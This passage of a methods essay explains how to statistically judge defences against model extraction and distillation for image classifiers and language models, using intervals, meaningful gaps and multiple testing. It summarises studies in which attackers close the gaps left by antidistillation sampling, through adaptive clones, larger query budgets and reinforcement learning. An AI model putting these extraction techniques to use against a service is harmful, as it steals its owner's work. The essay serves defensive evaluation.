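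The formulas need a value for $\tau$, which usually comes from a small pilot. Knopov and Shvai tested this approach by drawing pilots of five runs per arm from a public collection of 1,000 small CIFAR-10 networks that differ only in their seed. They used each pilot's variance to choose the size of the main experiment, aiming for an 80 per cent chance of success. The experiments succeeded only 60 to 66 per cent of the time, because most pilots underestimated the noise. Using a cautious upper estimate of the variance, about 1.7 times the measured value for a pilot of this size, raised the success rate to between 78 and 80 per cent but required about 50 per cent more runs. They also advise leaving the pilot runs out of the final test.

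No formula corrects for attacks that sometimes collapse. If one run in twenty fails completely, five runs against each model will often include no failure, and an equivalence test may find the defended and undefended models equivalent when the attack's true average results on them are far apart. A replicator should look at the individual runs before testing their averages.

### Choosing the smallest meaningful gap

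The smallest meaningful gap is the smallest one that would change the owner's decision, and it can't be determined from statistics. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses a margin of 5 points when testing whether eight language models in the same tier of its results are equivalent, because 30 to 48 points separate that tier from another. It also sensibly repeats the test with margins of 3 and 7 points. But a gap that is small next to another gap can still matter, so an owner would do better to compare the gap between defended and undefended models with the drawbacks of the defence and the attacker's gain.

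One way to judge a small gap is to compare it with the utility the victim loses. Suppose the owner would give up one point of the victim's accuracy only if the clone lost at least 5 points. A defence that lowers the victim's accuracy by 0.6 points then has to produce a gap of at least 0.6 × 5 = 3 points. The ratio is a business judgement, but writing it down forces the owner to make it before seeing the results. If a defence doesn't lower the victim's accuracy, the gap has to justify its other drawbacks. Cheng and colleagues' MISLEADER slightly improved the victim's accuracy, but the service has to run three networks for every answer.

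Another comparison is with the model that the attacker could train without the victim. Suppose an attacker with a few labelled dog photos could train a classifier with 79 per cent accuracy alone. If the clone of the undefended victim reaches 85 per cent, the theft is worth 6 points, and a 3-point gap removes half of its value. If the attacker could reach only 40 per cent alone, the theft is worth 45 points, and the same gap removes 7 per cent of it. In general, the share of the benefit that a defence removes is

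$$\frac{a_U-a_D}{a_U-a_0},$$

where $a_U$ and $a_D$ are the accuracies of the undefended and defended clones and $a_0$ is what the attacker could reach alone. Pushing the clone below $a_0$ gains nothing, since the attacker would simply use the other model.

The value of $a_0$ can be surprisingly high. In experiments by Shafran and colleagues, it was around 79 per cent for a CIFAR-10 attacker who held a tenth of the training images. Labelling those 5,000 images would cost $200 at the 4 cents per image they quote. A replicator can measure $a_0$ without a victim model by training the clone network on the attacker's in-distribution images with true labels.

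The importance of a 2-point gap also depends on the clone's accuracy. If accuracy drops from 95 to 93 per cent, errors rise from 50 to 70 per thousand images, an increase of 40 per cent, which a customer choosing between the original service and the copy might notice. If accuracy drops from 40 to 38 per cent, errors rise from 600 to 620 per thousand, or about 3 per cent, and a ten-class classifier that bad is useless with or without the defence. With a hundred classes, a clone with 40 per cent accuracy may be useful, so the judgement also depends on the task.

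Low accuracies are often noisier too. Cheng and colleagues' undefended CIFAR-10 clones had a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and their defended clones had one of 2.9 points. If both arms had the smaller standard deviation, the minimum of five runs per arm would be enough to detect a 2-point gap, but with the larger one it would take 33 runs per arm.

### Whether the gap lasts when the attacker spends more

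Most published gaps come from attacks with one query budget. If the defended clone is still improving when the budget runs out, the attacker can buy back some of the gap. Oliynyk and colleagues suggest judging an attack by how many queries it needs to reach the same performance as earlier ones, and the idea works equally well for defences. Let $Q_U(a)$ and $Q_D(a)$ be the numbers of queries needed to reach clone accuracy $a$ without and with the defence. The defence then multiplies the attacker's cost by

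$$M(a)=\frac{Q_D(a)}{Q_U(a)}.$$

Suppose that, with 50,000 queries, the undefended clone in the example reached 85.0 per cent and the defended clone 83.8 per cent. With 100,000 queries, the defended clone reached 85.3 per cent, a gain of 1.5 points. Accuracy tends to rise by a similar amount each time the budget doubles, over a short range, so closing the 1.2-point gap takes about 1.2/1.5 = 0.8 of a doubling. The attacker therefore needs about 87,000 queries, and $M$ is 1.74. If the service charges a dollar per thousand answers, the defence costs the attacker about $37 extra.

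Whether a cost increase like that stops an attacker depends on how profitable the theft was. Shafran and colleagues count an attack as successful if stealing the model costs less than building it. By their figures, an attacker who needs only 3,000 in-distribution CIFAR-10 images breaks even at 80 cents per answer. Doubling the queries would lower that to 40 cents, still ten times the market price of a label, so the attack stays profitable at ordinary prices. An attacker who needs 20 million generated queries already loses money if the service charges much more than a hundredth of a cent per answer, so a defence that doubles the number of queries adds little.

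A gap that persists as the attacker sends more queries is more valuable than a larger one that closes quickly. Against the Ensemble of Diverse Models (EDM), an attacker who sent five altered copies of each image, and so used five times as many queries, cut the CIFAR-100 gap from 11.8 points to 2.0. Cheng and colleagues report a more lasting gap for MISLEADER on MNIST. With 2 million queries, a data-free attack produced a clone with 98.8 per cent accuracy from the undefended digit classifier, but only 11.8 per cent from the defended one. With ten times as many queries, the clone of the defended classifier still reached only 14.1 per cent, and guessing gives about 10. But this was a soft-label attack, and they do not report the hard-label equivalent for MNIST.

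A replicator should therefore run both arms at two or three budgets, for instance 50,000, 100,000 and 200,000 queries. If the defended clone levels off below the undefended one, the gap is lasting. If the two curves run parallel, the defence only increases the number of queries an attacker needs, and $M$ measures the increase.

### Published gaps under five points

Cheng and colleagues' main results for MISLEADER show how much a reader can learn from reported standard deviations. They ran two data-free attacks, one with soft labels and one with hard labels, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with three clone architectures, for a total of twelve settings. For each setting, they give the mean and standard deviation of clone accuracy over five repeats with no defence, with MISLEADER and with six rival defences.

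MISLEADER's own clone gaps are mostly large. On CIFAR-10 with soft labels, they range from 35.4 to 46.7 points, although the text of the paper gives the range as 42 to 47. With hard labels, they range from 8.4 to 13.6 points. If the attacker may choose the better of the two attacks, a ResNet-18 clone reaches 87.4 per cent without the defence and 71.0 with it, a gap of 16 points, which is large enough to interpret without an equivalence test.

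The same table also contains small gaps. The table below shows four of them, including two between MISLEADER and a rival. ACT fine-tunes the victim so that its answers change most on out-of-distribution inputs, and DNF uses networks that can answer from an early layer. In each row, the difference is the first model's clone accuracy minus the second's, so a positive number favours the second. The intervals are calculated as if the five repeats were independent.

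| Comparison | Clone accuracies | Difference | 95% interval | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence and random noise, CIFAR-10, soft labels, ResNet-18 | 87.36 ± 0.78; 84.28 ± 1.37 | 3.1 | 1.4 to 4.8 | 1.7 to 4.4 |
| No defence and Prediction Poisoning, CIFAR-10, hard labels, ResNet-18 | 84.67 ± 1.90; 84.06 ± 1.87 | 0.6 | −2.1 to 3.4 | −1.6 to 2.8 |
| ACT and MISLEADER, CIFAR-10, soft labels, MobileNetV2 | 40.32 ± 2.96; 39.82 ± 1.73 | 0.5 | −3.2 to 4.2 | −2.4 to 3.4 |
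| DNF and MISLEADER, CIFAR-100, hard labels, ResNet-18 | 52.98 ± 2.24; 55.82 ± 1.39 | −2.8 | −5.7 to 0.0 | −5.1 to −0.6 |

Adding random noise to the probabilities clearly lowered the clone's accuracy. If the smallest meaningful gap is 3 points, the importance of this drop is undecided, because its 90 per cent interval runs from 1.7 to 4.4 points. For Prediction Poisoning under hard labels, the data exclude a 3-point gap but not a 2-point one. The three older defences that distort the probabilities show the same pattern under hard labels. All 18 of their gaps lie between −0.9 and 1.0 points, which is strong evidence that they do very little against an attacker who ignores the probabilities.

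The comparison with ACT doesn't show which defence is better. MISLEADER's clone was half a point less accurate than ACT's, but either defence could be better by 3 points or more. MISLEADER has the lowest clone accuracy in eleven of the twelve settings, and in nine of those its lead over the best rival is under 5 points. Several of these leads may be real, since eleven out of twelve would be unlikely by chance if the defences were equally good. But a replicator who tried one of the closest settings and found ACT ahead would not have contradicted the paper.

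All of these intervals are probably too narrow, because some of the figures almost certainly come from other papers and the five repeats may be five clones of one victim. The true uncertainty could then be about three times as large, as in the earlier example. If so, the interval for random noise, the only gap that looked clearly different from zero, would run from about −2 to 8 and include zero.

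MISLEADER gives no error estimates for its KnockoffNets results. On CIFAR-10, the clone reached 54.9 per cent accuracy against MISLEADER and 59.2 per cent against the best competing defence, a combination of the EDM and MeCo. The paper describes its margin over every rival as at least 5 per cent, but here it is 4.3 percentage points. A more serious problem is that some of the baseline figures were almost certainly copied. The accuracies for the undefended victim and for the EDM match those that Kariyappa and colleagues published in 2021 on all three datasets, to the precision that paper reports. MISLEADER's gap therefore compares a clone from one set of experiments with a baseline from another. Earlier re-runs of KnockoffNets by a single team differed by 16 points on one victim. A lead of 4.3 points between different laboratories, without error estimates, is a reason to compare the defences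 in a new experiment, but it does not show that MISLEADER is better.

### Many comparisons and the best one

A replicator with a grid of outlier sets, query sets and attacks will produce a dozen gaps or more, and some will look good by luck. If a defence has no effect in any of twelve independent settings, and each gap is tested against zero at the 5 per cent level, the chance that at least one appears significant is $1-0.95^{12}$, or 46 per cent.

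The largest gap is also biased upwards. With a standard error of 0.81 points, the largest of twelve independent gaps will average about 1.3 points when every true gap is zero. The 1.2-point gap in the running example would be unremarkable as the largest of twelve, but it would deserve more attention if it were the only one measured. Readers can't tell which case applies unless the paper lists every comparison.

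One remedy is to divide the 5 per cent threshold by the number of comparisons. With twelve comparisons, a gap in the example would have to exceed about 3.2 points to count as different from zero, up from 1.9. This is stricter than necessary when the cells are related, as they are when they share victim models. It is usually better to name one or two main cells in advance and treat the rest as exploratory. If an exploratory cell looks interesting, the replicator can run it again with new seeds and report the new result, which is free of selection bias.

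Knopov and Shvai point out that separate verdicts for each cell need a correction for multiple testing, because each verdict is another chance of a false claim. They say no correction is needed for testing one gap against both 2 and 3 points, or for a single claim that the gap is negligible in every cell, since that claim requires every test to succeed.

Averaging across the grid avoids the problem because it measures something different, but it can hide the gap in each setting, which is what the replicator wants to know. In Knopov and Shvai's comparison of two training methods, the average AUROC over five test sets differed by 0.6 points, but one method was 2.8 points better on one test set and 1.2 points worse on another. A defence with a gap of 10 points on matched queries and −8 on mismatched ones would have an average gap of 1 point, which is far from the gap for either attacker.

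Taking the maximum is a legitimate way to choose the strongest attack if the same rule applies to the defended and undefended models. The gap should be measured on different runs from those used to choose the attack, or the maximum will again partly reflect luck.

### Four verdicts

The replicator can now draw a conclusion from the intervals. The numbers in the last column are invented and assume a standard error of 0.81 points, five victim models per arm and a smallest meaningful gap of 3 points.

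| Verdict | Evidence needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | The 90% interval lies above the smallest meaningful gap, with the original auxiliary data and with changed outlier and query sets | Gaps of 6.0 (4.5 to 7.5) on matched queries and 5.5 (4.0 to 7.0) on mismatched ones |
| Confirmed only with the original auxiliary data | The 90% interval lies above the smallest meaningful gap with the original data and below it with changed data | 6.0 (4.5 to 7.5) on matched queries and 0.9 (−0.6 to 2.4) on mismatched ones |
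| No meaningful effect | The 90% interval lies below the smallest meaningful gap with the original data and with changed data, in settings where the attack works without the defence | 1.2 (−0.3 to 2.7) and 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9) |
| Inconclusive | The 90% interval contains the smallest meaningful gap | 2.5 (1.0 to 4.0) |

All four assume that the replicator has matched utility, used their own undefended baseline and let the attacker use hard labels. A verdict also needs to be reported with its query budget, because a gap at 50,000 queries may disappear at 200,000.

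The standard for "confirmed" is stricter than statistical significance. In the example, the gap of 2.5 points has a 95 per cent interval from 0.6 to 4.4, so most papers would call it a significant improvement. The replicator has shown that the defence has an effect, but not that the effect is large enough, and an owner shouldn't deploy it on that evidence. The replicator should report both facts, because "inconclusive" alone could suggest that the defence had no measurable effect.

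To conclude that a defence has no meaningful effect, the replicator also has to show that the undefended clone was accurate enough to reveal one. If the defended victim is more accurate than in the original paper, the replicator may have set the defence too weakly. The first check is therefore whether the undefended clone and the defended victim are about as accurate as the published ones.

The verdict on whether a defence is useful does not depend on whether the gap matches the published number. Suppose the original paper reported a gap of 20 points and the replicator finds 6, with an interval from 4.5 to 7.5. The replication confirms that the defence is useful, but not that the gap is as large as published. Both findings belong in the report, along with the published gap's uncertainty, if the paper gives one.

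If the gap is 6 points with the original data and 2.5 points with changed data, the defence is confirmed in the first case and inconclusive in the second, and the report needs to give both verdicts. The result does not belong in the second row of the table, because the replicator has not shown that the protection disappears. More victim models in the mismatched cells would be the best use of the remaining computing time.

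### Publishing a negative result

A result of "no meaningful effect" helps other researchers only if they can find it. Oliynyk and colleagues encourage researchers to share negative results, especially from tests of defences, so that others don't waste time and computing power repeating the same failure. Such results are hard to publish, which may be one reason stand-alone replications of extraction defences are rare.

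Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that machine-learning conferences have no proper mechanism for correcting the papers they accept. They describe a new training algorithm that appeared to beat a standard one because its authors had tuned the standard one badly. The researcher who noticed said the field would not value a publication on it, and the correction never appeared outside Twitter. Even published criticism may go unseen, and they mention a critique in the journal *Distill* that has 2 per cent as many citations as the paper it answered. An author can also dismiss a critical blog post because, unlike the flawed paper, it has not been peer reviewed.

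The proposed "Refutations and Critiques" track would let the criticised authors take part in the review. It would include papers whose results are reproducible but whose conclusions go too far. This suits extraction defences well, because a defence tested on its own outlier set may reproduce perfectly and still not protect against attackers who use other data.

Conferences have started to add tracks for replication studies. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* announced that the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which began in 2018, would become an official conference track in December 2026. The organisers value a careful failure to reproduce a result as highly as a confirmation. Papers must first pass review at the journal TMLR. ISSRE's *Call for Papers* introduced a similar track at that software-reliability conference the same year, and also invites authors to describe the failed attempts behind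 their published successes.

NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* limits the 2026 track to claims published since 2025. This excludes older extraction defences, including Adaptive Misinformation, the EDM and InI, which depend most directly on an outlier set. A study comparing them with newer defences might still qualify, as might a replication of a 2025 defence that includes them as baselines.

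A negative result can also be wrong, which may put people off a defence that works. The replicator can reduce this risk by sending the code and results to the original authors before publishing and correcting any settings they say are wrong. The paper should give the smallest meaningful gap and when it was chosen, the accuracy of every clone, and the 90 per cent interval for each main cell. If the interval is too wide to exclude a useful gap, the replicator should describe the result as "inconclusive" in the title. The runs are still worth publishing, because another team can add results from its own victim models.

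## Applying the tests to defences for language models

When the victim is a language model, it writes its answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It picks each token at random, using probabilities it assigns to every token in its vocabulary. Most services don't reveal these probabilities, so the attacker sees only the chosen tokens, which resemble hard labels. But one answer can contain hundreds of tokens. If the victim also writes out its working, known as a reasoning trace, the clone can learn how to solve a problem as well as the solution.

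The attacker usually makes the clone by taking a smaller model that someone else has already trained and published, and fine-tuning it, or training it a little further, on the victim's answers. The starting model can already do a lot before the attack, so the defender gains nothing more by pushing the clone's test score below the starting model's.

The auxiliary data change too, with the attacker's query set becoming a pool of prompts. The defender rarely has an outlier set, because people ask language models about almost anything, so few prompts look out of place. Many defences instead use a proxy student, which is a small model that stands in for the clone, and a dataset that defines the proxy's loss. This dataset determines what the defence tries to make the clone bad at. A replicator has to record the prompts, the proxy and the dataset used for the loss.

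### Antidistillation sampling

*Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) changes how the victim model picks tokens without changing its weights. It aims to favour tokens that are fairly likely under the victim model but would make a clone worse if it trained on them.

Let $\theta_P$ be the proxy's weights and $\ell(\theta_P)$ its loss on the defender's chosen dataset. Suppose a clone trains on the token $x_{t+1}$, which follows the text $x_{1:t}$. One training step of size $\eta$ makes that token more probable and changes the loss by

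$$\Delta(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1:t})=\ell\big(\theta_P+\eta\,\nabla\log p(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1:t};\theta_P)\big)-\ell(\theta_P).$$

A positive value means that training on the token harms the proxy. Computing this directly would take a separate gradient for every token in the vocabulary. For small steps, though, $\Delta/\eta$ is the inner product of two gradients, the token's and the loss's, and an inner product is the same in either order. So the defender can move the proxy's weights once, in the direction that increases the loss, and see which tokens become more probable:

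$$\hat\Delta(\cdot\mid x_{1:t})=\frac{\log p(\cdot\mid x_{1:t};\theta_P+\epsilon\nabla\ell(\theta_P))-\log p(\cdot\mid x_{1:t};\theta_P)}{\epsilon}.$$

This takes one gradient in advance and two runs of the proxy per token. The victim, with weights $\theta_T$, then draws its next token from

$$\frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\frac{1}{\tau}\log p(\cdot\mid x_{1:t};\theta_T)+\lambda\,\hat\Delta(\cdot\mid x_{1:t})\Big).$$

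$Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1, and a higher temperature $\tau$ makes the choice more random. The strength $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty, and at $\lambda=0$ the victim behaves normally.

Suppose the victim has written "half of 100 is" and assigns 0.80 to "50", 0.15 to "fifty" and 0.05 to "let". If $\tau$ is 1 and the three values of $\lambda\hat\Delta$ are −0.5, 0 and 1, the new probabilities are 0.63, 0.19 and 0.18. The victim will still usually write "50", but "let" is now more than three times as likely as before.

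In the main experiments, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model was the victim, Qwen2.5-3B was the proxy and Llama-3.2-3B was the clone. The models were tested on GSM8K (school maths word problems) and MATH (competition problems). Savani and colleagues compared their defence, antidistillation sampling, with ordinary sampling at higher temperatures, which also makes the answers worse, so readers can compare the two at equal victim accuracy. With antidistillation sampling, the victim could still score 70 per cent while the clone scored below the model it was trained from. When only the temperature was raised, the victim's score had to drop to 20 per cent for the same effect.

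Another control shuffles the penalties among the tokens and flips their signs at random. This keeps the amount of disturbance but removes the proxy's information, so a replicator should include it to check whether the proxy matters.

Accuracy is an incomplete measure of utility here. In a published sample from a setting where the victim scored 71 per cent, the trace begins by repeating the word "fiber" and refusing to discuss painting sales, then solves the problem correctly. It would therefore count as a success in an accuracy test. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026), which proposes a defence, argues that evaluations must also cover whether the traces are fluent and usable.

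The same value of the strength parameter $\lambda$ can have different effects in different papers. In Savani and colleagues' April 2025 version, the victim scored 71 per cent on GSM8K at a $\lambda$ of 0.0036. Using the same three models, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) found in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* that the victim still scored at least 70 per cent at a $\lambda$ of up to 0.107, about 30 times as high. The later code probably scales the penalty differently. A replicator should therefore match the victim's accuracy rather than reuse a published value of $\lambda$.

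DOGe, also from 2025, is one of two other defences with the same goal. It retrains only the victim's final layer. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) describe DOGe as pushing the victim's probabilities as far as possible from a proxy student's. DOGe adds little or no time per token, but changing its strength requires retraining.

Trace Rewriting samples from the victim as usual, then alters the reasoning. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) reports that rewritten traces cut clones' accuracy to about 10 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, roughly what guessing gives. A version that swapped only 30 tokens per trace had a limited effect. The starting model presumably beats guessing, so part of the drop to 10 per cent would not count as protection.

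### Gaps too small for a single run

An October 2026 benchmark, *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, ran the same tests on these three defences and on seven others that detect suspicious prompts or help an owner prove that a suspect model is a copy. It covers six attacks but tested the three distillation defences against only three. The victim was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the clone started as Qwen2.5-7B, and the attacker sent 1,000 prompts. Accuracy is the average over six public tests.

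SeqKD trains the clone directly on the victim's answers. QEDKS generates prompts from a few seed questions, and SODA trains the clone to prefer the victim's answers to its own.

| Attack | Undefended clone | Clone under antidistillation sampling | Gap, antidistillation sampling | Gap, DOGe | Gap, Trace Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 57.62 | 56.79 | 0.83 | 1.07 | 0.34 |
| QEDKS | 63.34 | 59.83 | 3.51 | −0.43 | 0.78 |
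| SODA | 57.68 | 58.26 | −0.58 | 0.20 | 0.59 |

Each cell is a single run. The benchmark fixes its seeds and gives no standard errors, and the paper calls its comparisons "paired, descriptive", so the noise has to be estimated another way. The finite number of test questions gives each average a standard error of about 0.5 points, though some of that cancels when clones are compared, because they all answer the same questions.

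Two undefended SeqKD clones elsewhere in the paper give a better clue to the variation between runs. According to the paper, both used the same Llama models and 1,000 prompts, but one scored 61.10 per cent and the other 58.29. Eight of the nine gaps in the table are smaller than this 2.8-point difference, though some of it may come from an undocumented change in settings.

The ninth gap, 3.51 points, is the largest of the nine, so it probably overstates the defence's effect. If the smallest meaningful gap is 3 points, all these results are inconclusive. They do not confirm that antidistillation sampling works against QEDKS or show that it fails against SeqKD.

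A deeper problem with the SeqKD and SODA rows is that the undefended attack may have taught the clones very little. The benchmark also scores how closely a clone's answers resemble the victim's, on a scale where unrelated texts score around zero. The undefended SeqKD clone scored −0.019. For the Llama models, SeqKD accuracy was 60.70, 61.10 and 60.54 per cent with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 prompts, so the victim's answers seem to have had little effect.

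The training settings may explain why QEDKS was the only attack that showed a sizeable gap. SeqKD made one pass through 1,000 examples in batches of 32, which is about 31 updates to the clone. QEDKS made about 125 updates at ten times the learning rate. Testing the clone before training would show whether SeqKD taught it anything.

The benchmark also differs from the original experiment in almost every respect. Savani and colleagues tested a reasoning model on maths. In the benchmark's main prompt pool, 80 per cent of prompts come from chat logs and 6 per cent are maths problems. Five of the benchmark's six tests are multiple choice. The benchmark uses one strength, $\lambda=0.1$, and does not report the victim's accuracy with the defence on, so readers can't tell whether the setting was mild or severe. If the protection did disappear, the victim, prompts, tests or strength could explain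 it.

The prompt detectors also did best against QEDKS. Two of the three flagged every batch of its prompts, and none flagged more than 5 per cent of SeqKD batches. But the benchmark checked for false alarms on only four batches of honest prompts, and a detector that flags none of four could still flag up to half of all honest batches.

In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) tested simpler defences and had the same problem with small gaps. The victim was Qwen3-14B, the clone started as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the 10,000 prompts covered maths, code and general requests. Jiang applied nine defences to one stored set of the victim's answers, which removed one source of noise from the comparison.

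| Defence | Clone, maths | Clone, code | Victim's loss in maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 91.5 | None |
| Light paraphrase | 66.0 | 92.7 | About 0% |
| Medium paraphrase | 63.4 | 90.9 | 0% |
| Heavy paraphrase | 69.4 | 90.2 | 8% |
| Wrong answers to 30% of prompts | 66.6 | 93.9 | 24% |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4 | 93.9 | 84% |

Jiang concludes that paraphrasing gives essentially no protection. The overall pattern supports this, since heavier paraphrasing did not make the clone steadily worse, but no single row is enough to prove it. The maths test has 500 questions, so the difference between two clones has a standard error of up to 3 points, even before counting variation between training runs. The light paraphrase's measured gap is 1.8 points, but the true gap could easily be −3 or 6. On code, the rise from 91.5 to 93.9 per cent is four extra problems out of 164, which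 is weak evidence for Jiang's suggestion that corrupted data might reduce overfitting.

Removing the reasoning had a large effect, but the 36-point gap overstates the protection. Jiang notes that the clone was substantially worse than the starting model, so an attacker would discard it. The victim's maths accuracy also fell from 78.4 to 12.6 per cent, which no owner would accept for a maths service.

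Training a 72-billion-parameter victim five times is impractical, so the victim has to stay fixed across repeats. The defence's variation then comes from the prompts, the victim's sampled answers and the data sampled for the proxy's loss. Fine-tuning five clones on one stored set of answers would be pseudoreplication, just as attacking one image classifier five times is. Each repeat needs fresh prompts and fresh answers, which takes far less compute than training a victim.

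### Attackers who do a little more

Three studies from 2026 kept antidistillation sampling and changed the attacker. They are more informative than the benchmark because their undefended attacks clearly worked.

Allouah and colleagues used the same victim, proxy and clone as Savani and colleagues. On GSM8K, the defence lowered the victim's accuracy from 87.2 to 82.1 per cent. The accuracy of a clone that trained on all the answers alike fell 23 points to about 34 per cent, replicating the original claim. A clone that adapted by concentrating on the more useful answers reached 51.5 per cent, against 56.7 for its undefended counterpart, which reduced the gap from 23 points to about 5.

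They ran three seeds and give standard errors, so the smaller gap can be judged. For the adaptive clones, the 90 per cent interval runs from about 1 to 9.5 points. The defence probably still has some effect, but the interval contains 3 points, so even this result is inconclusive. On MATH, the undefended clone scored only about 15 per cent, which left little room for any defence to show an effect.

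Libon and colleagues argue that a defence can only be judged against a stated threat model. Theirs specifies how many queries the attacker can send, how many different prompts the attacker has, and what the service's interface allows. They fixed the prompts at 5,231 GSM8K problems and varied the other two. Processing the answers on the attacker's own computer, with no extra queries, lifted the clone above the starting model at every setting where the victim kept 70 per cent accuracy.

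With twice as many queries as prompts, the clone was almost as accurate as a clone of the undefended model at the defence's three weakest settings. One small extra freedom in the interface almost closed the gap at every setting tested, given a large enough query budget. Depending on the assumptions, the same defence reduces the clone's accuracy by about 40 per cent or by only a few per cent.

They also propose a fair way to choose the query budget, which gives the attacker more queries when the defence is stronger. A defence that makes the victim err more often forces honest users to ask again, and the attacker should get at least as many attempts per problem as those users need. If the victim is right 70 per cent of the time, a user needs about $1/0.7=1.4$ attempts per problem, so an attacker with 5,231 prompts should get about 7,500 queries. The true figure is higher, because the victim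 fails repeatedly on some problems.

Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, added reinforcement learning after the attack. Companies that build reasoning models usually follow fine-tuning with this kind of training, which rewards the model for correct answers. Javaheri and colleagues argue that a serious attacker would do the same, so straight after fine-tuning is too early to measure the clone.

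The three tested settings of the defence lowered the victim's performance by 10, 30 and 86 per cent in relative terms. All three made the clone perform worse at first. After reinforcement learning, the clones from the two milder settings performed almost as well as the clone of the undefended victim, and better than a model trained with reinforcement learning alone. The strongest setting still lowered the clone's performance, but it also left the victim too poor to be worth copying.

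The clone had only half a billion parameters and came from the Qwen family. Javaheri and colleagues note that reinforcement learning results on some Qwen models do not generalise to other families, so the experiment needs repeating with another clone. Still, an owner can't control what an attacker does later, and a gap that lasts only until the next stage of training has little value.

All three studies concern antidistillation sampling, and two of them use the same three models. They provide much less evidence about DOGe and Trace Rewriting, although Allouah and colleagues examined a defence that rewrites traces and found that it could badly damage the traces' quality.

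### The same method on image classifiers

Ullah and Khojasteh (2026), in *ADS-C*, applied antidistillation sampling to image classifiers, where the attacker receives the full list of probabilities. Without modification, the method affected neither model at low strengths. At $\lambda=0.5$ on CIFAR-100, the clone lost 5.9 points and the victim lost 12.2, so the owner would have done better to deploy a slightly worse classifier.

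They traced the problem to overconfidence. Their CIFAR-10 victim typically gives its top class a probability above 0.99999, so a small penalty has no visible effect. For a minority of images, the top two classes have similar probabilities, and the same penalty changes which one comes first. The penalty is about equally strong on both kinds of image because its formula doesn't depend on how close the top two probabilities are.

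Their version, ADS-C, sets a separate limit for each image:

$$\lambda(x)=\text{clip}\Big(\min_{j:\,c_j>0}\frac{\text{gap}_j-m}{c_j},\;0,\;\lambda\Big).$$

Here $\text{gap}_j$ is the difference in log-probability between the top class and class $j$, $c_j$ is how fast the penalty closes that gap, and $m$ is a small reserve, set to 0.05. "Clip" keeps the result between 0 and $\lambda$. Suppose the dog-breed classifier gives husky 0.7, beagle 0.2 and poodle 0.1, and the penalty closes the gaps at rates of 2 for beagle and 5 for poodle. The limits are 0.60 for beagle and 0.38 for poodle, and the service uses the smaller one. The user receives 0.39 for husky, 0.24 for beagle and 0.37 for poodle, so husky narrowly stays on top.

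Ullah and Khojasteh prove that the defence cannot change the victim's accuracy. Clones trained on the altered probabilities lost 17.4 points on CIFAR-100, 29.6 on CIFAR-10 and 13.3 on Tiny-ImageNet. The attacker gets images from the victim's training distribution, so the result doesn't depend on an outlier set.

But like other defences that preserve the top class, ADS-C does no better than returning only hard labels. The hard-label clone beat the defended soft-label clone by 17.1 points on CIFAR-100 and 29.7 points on CIFAR-10. If these are the same defended clones as in the losses above, the hard-label clone came within 0.3 points of the undefended one on both datasets, so an attacker who can choose the label type loses almost nothing.

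Ullah and Khojasteh correctly say that this removes the reason to copy the probabilities, but in these experiments the probabilities had given the attacker almost no advantage to begin with. The defence also gives honest users less accurate probabilities. In the dog example, the altered answer is an $\ell_1$ distance of 0.62 from the true one, slightly further than the bare label "husky" at 0.6.

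### The case for cheaper defences

Researchers on the defenders' side have mostly responded by accepting partial protection and trying to make it cheap. Allouah and colleagues propose a defence called Product-of-Experts, which blends the victim's probabilities with the proxy's:

$$p(y)\propto p_{\text{victim}}(y)^{1-\gamma}\;p_{\text{proxy}}(y)^{\gamma}.$$

Product-of-Experts favours tokens to which both models assign high probability, and $\gamma$ sets the proxy's weight. On GSM8K it took 1.6 times the normal generation time, against 2.9 times for antidistillation sampling. Its traces were also more readable according to an AI judge whose scores agreed well with a human rater's. Against adaptive clones, Product-of-Experts left a gap of 7.3 points and antidistillation sampling left one of 5.2. This 2.1-point difference has a standard error of nearly 2 points, so it doesn't show which defence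 protects better.

The defence in *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) alters only a few influential parts of each trace, so that an attacker is less likely to notice it and adapt.

*Antidistillation is Cheap* (Ngo and Chattopadhyay, November 2026) describes a defence in which the service shifts the victim's internal activations when a detector flags a user as an attacker. The victim then writes in an unhelpful style, for instance by following a dead end before correcting itself. Honest users get normal answers, and the method needs neither a proxy nor retraining. On GSM8K, three of the four clones lost roughly 9 to 11 per cent of accuracy, and the strongest, Qwen3-8B, lost 6 or 7 per cent. It is unclear whether these are percentage points or relative decreases.

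Ngo and Chattopadhyay report that when only half of the training answers carried the altered style, the clones did about as well as with none, and the damage became pronounced only at three quarters. The defence therefore needs a detector that catches most of an attacker's queries, but they did not build or test one. A simple paraphrasing model failed to undo the damage, but a capable language model largely undid it, and some of the most disruptive styles then became easier to learn from.

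They argue that the defence is still worthwhile because it raises the attacker's costs. That claim is reasonable to test, but the test needs runs at several budgets, including one that covers a capable rewriting model.

### Changing the prompts or the proxy

Few studies have varied the auxiliary data for a language-model defence, and none discussed here uses a crossed design. Savani and colleagues did use a proxy and a clone from different model families, which is better than using the same model for both. Allouah and colleagues replaced their 3-billion-parameter proxy with a 1.5-billion one from the same family. This changed how strongly a given setting acted, but adaptive clones still did better than ordinary ones. Ullah and Khojasteh tried a different proxy for image classifiers but checked only whether the penalty adjusted to close calls, and it still did not.

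Ngo and Chattopadhyay point out that DOGe's proxy must also split text into the same tokens as the victim, so a replicator can't freely swap in a proxy from another model family.

There is even less evidence about prompts. Libon and colleagues used the same pool of prompts throughout because changing it would have required another dataset. The benchmark compares prompts from a fixed pool with prompts that QEDKS generates, but it also changes the training settings at the same time.

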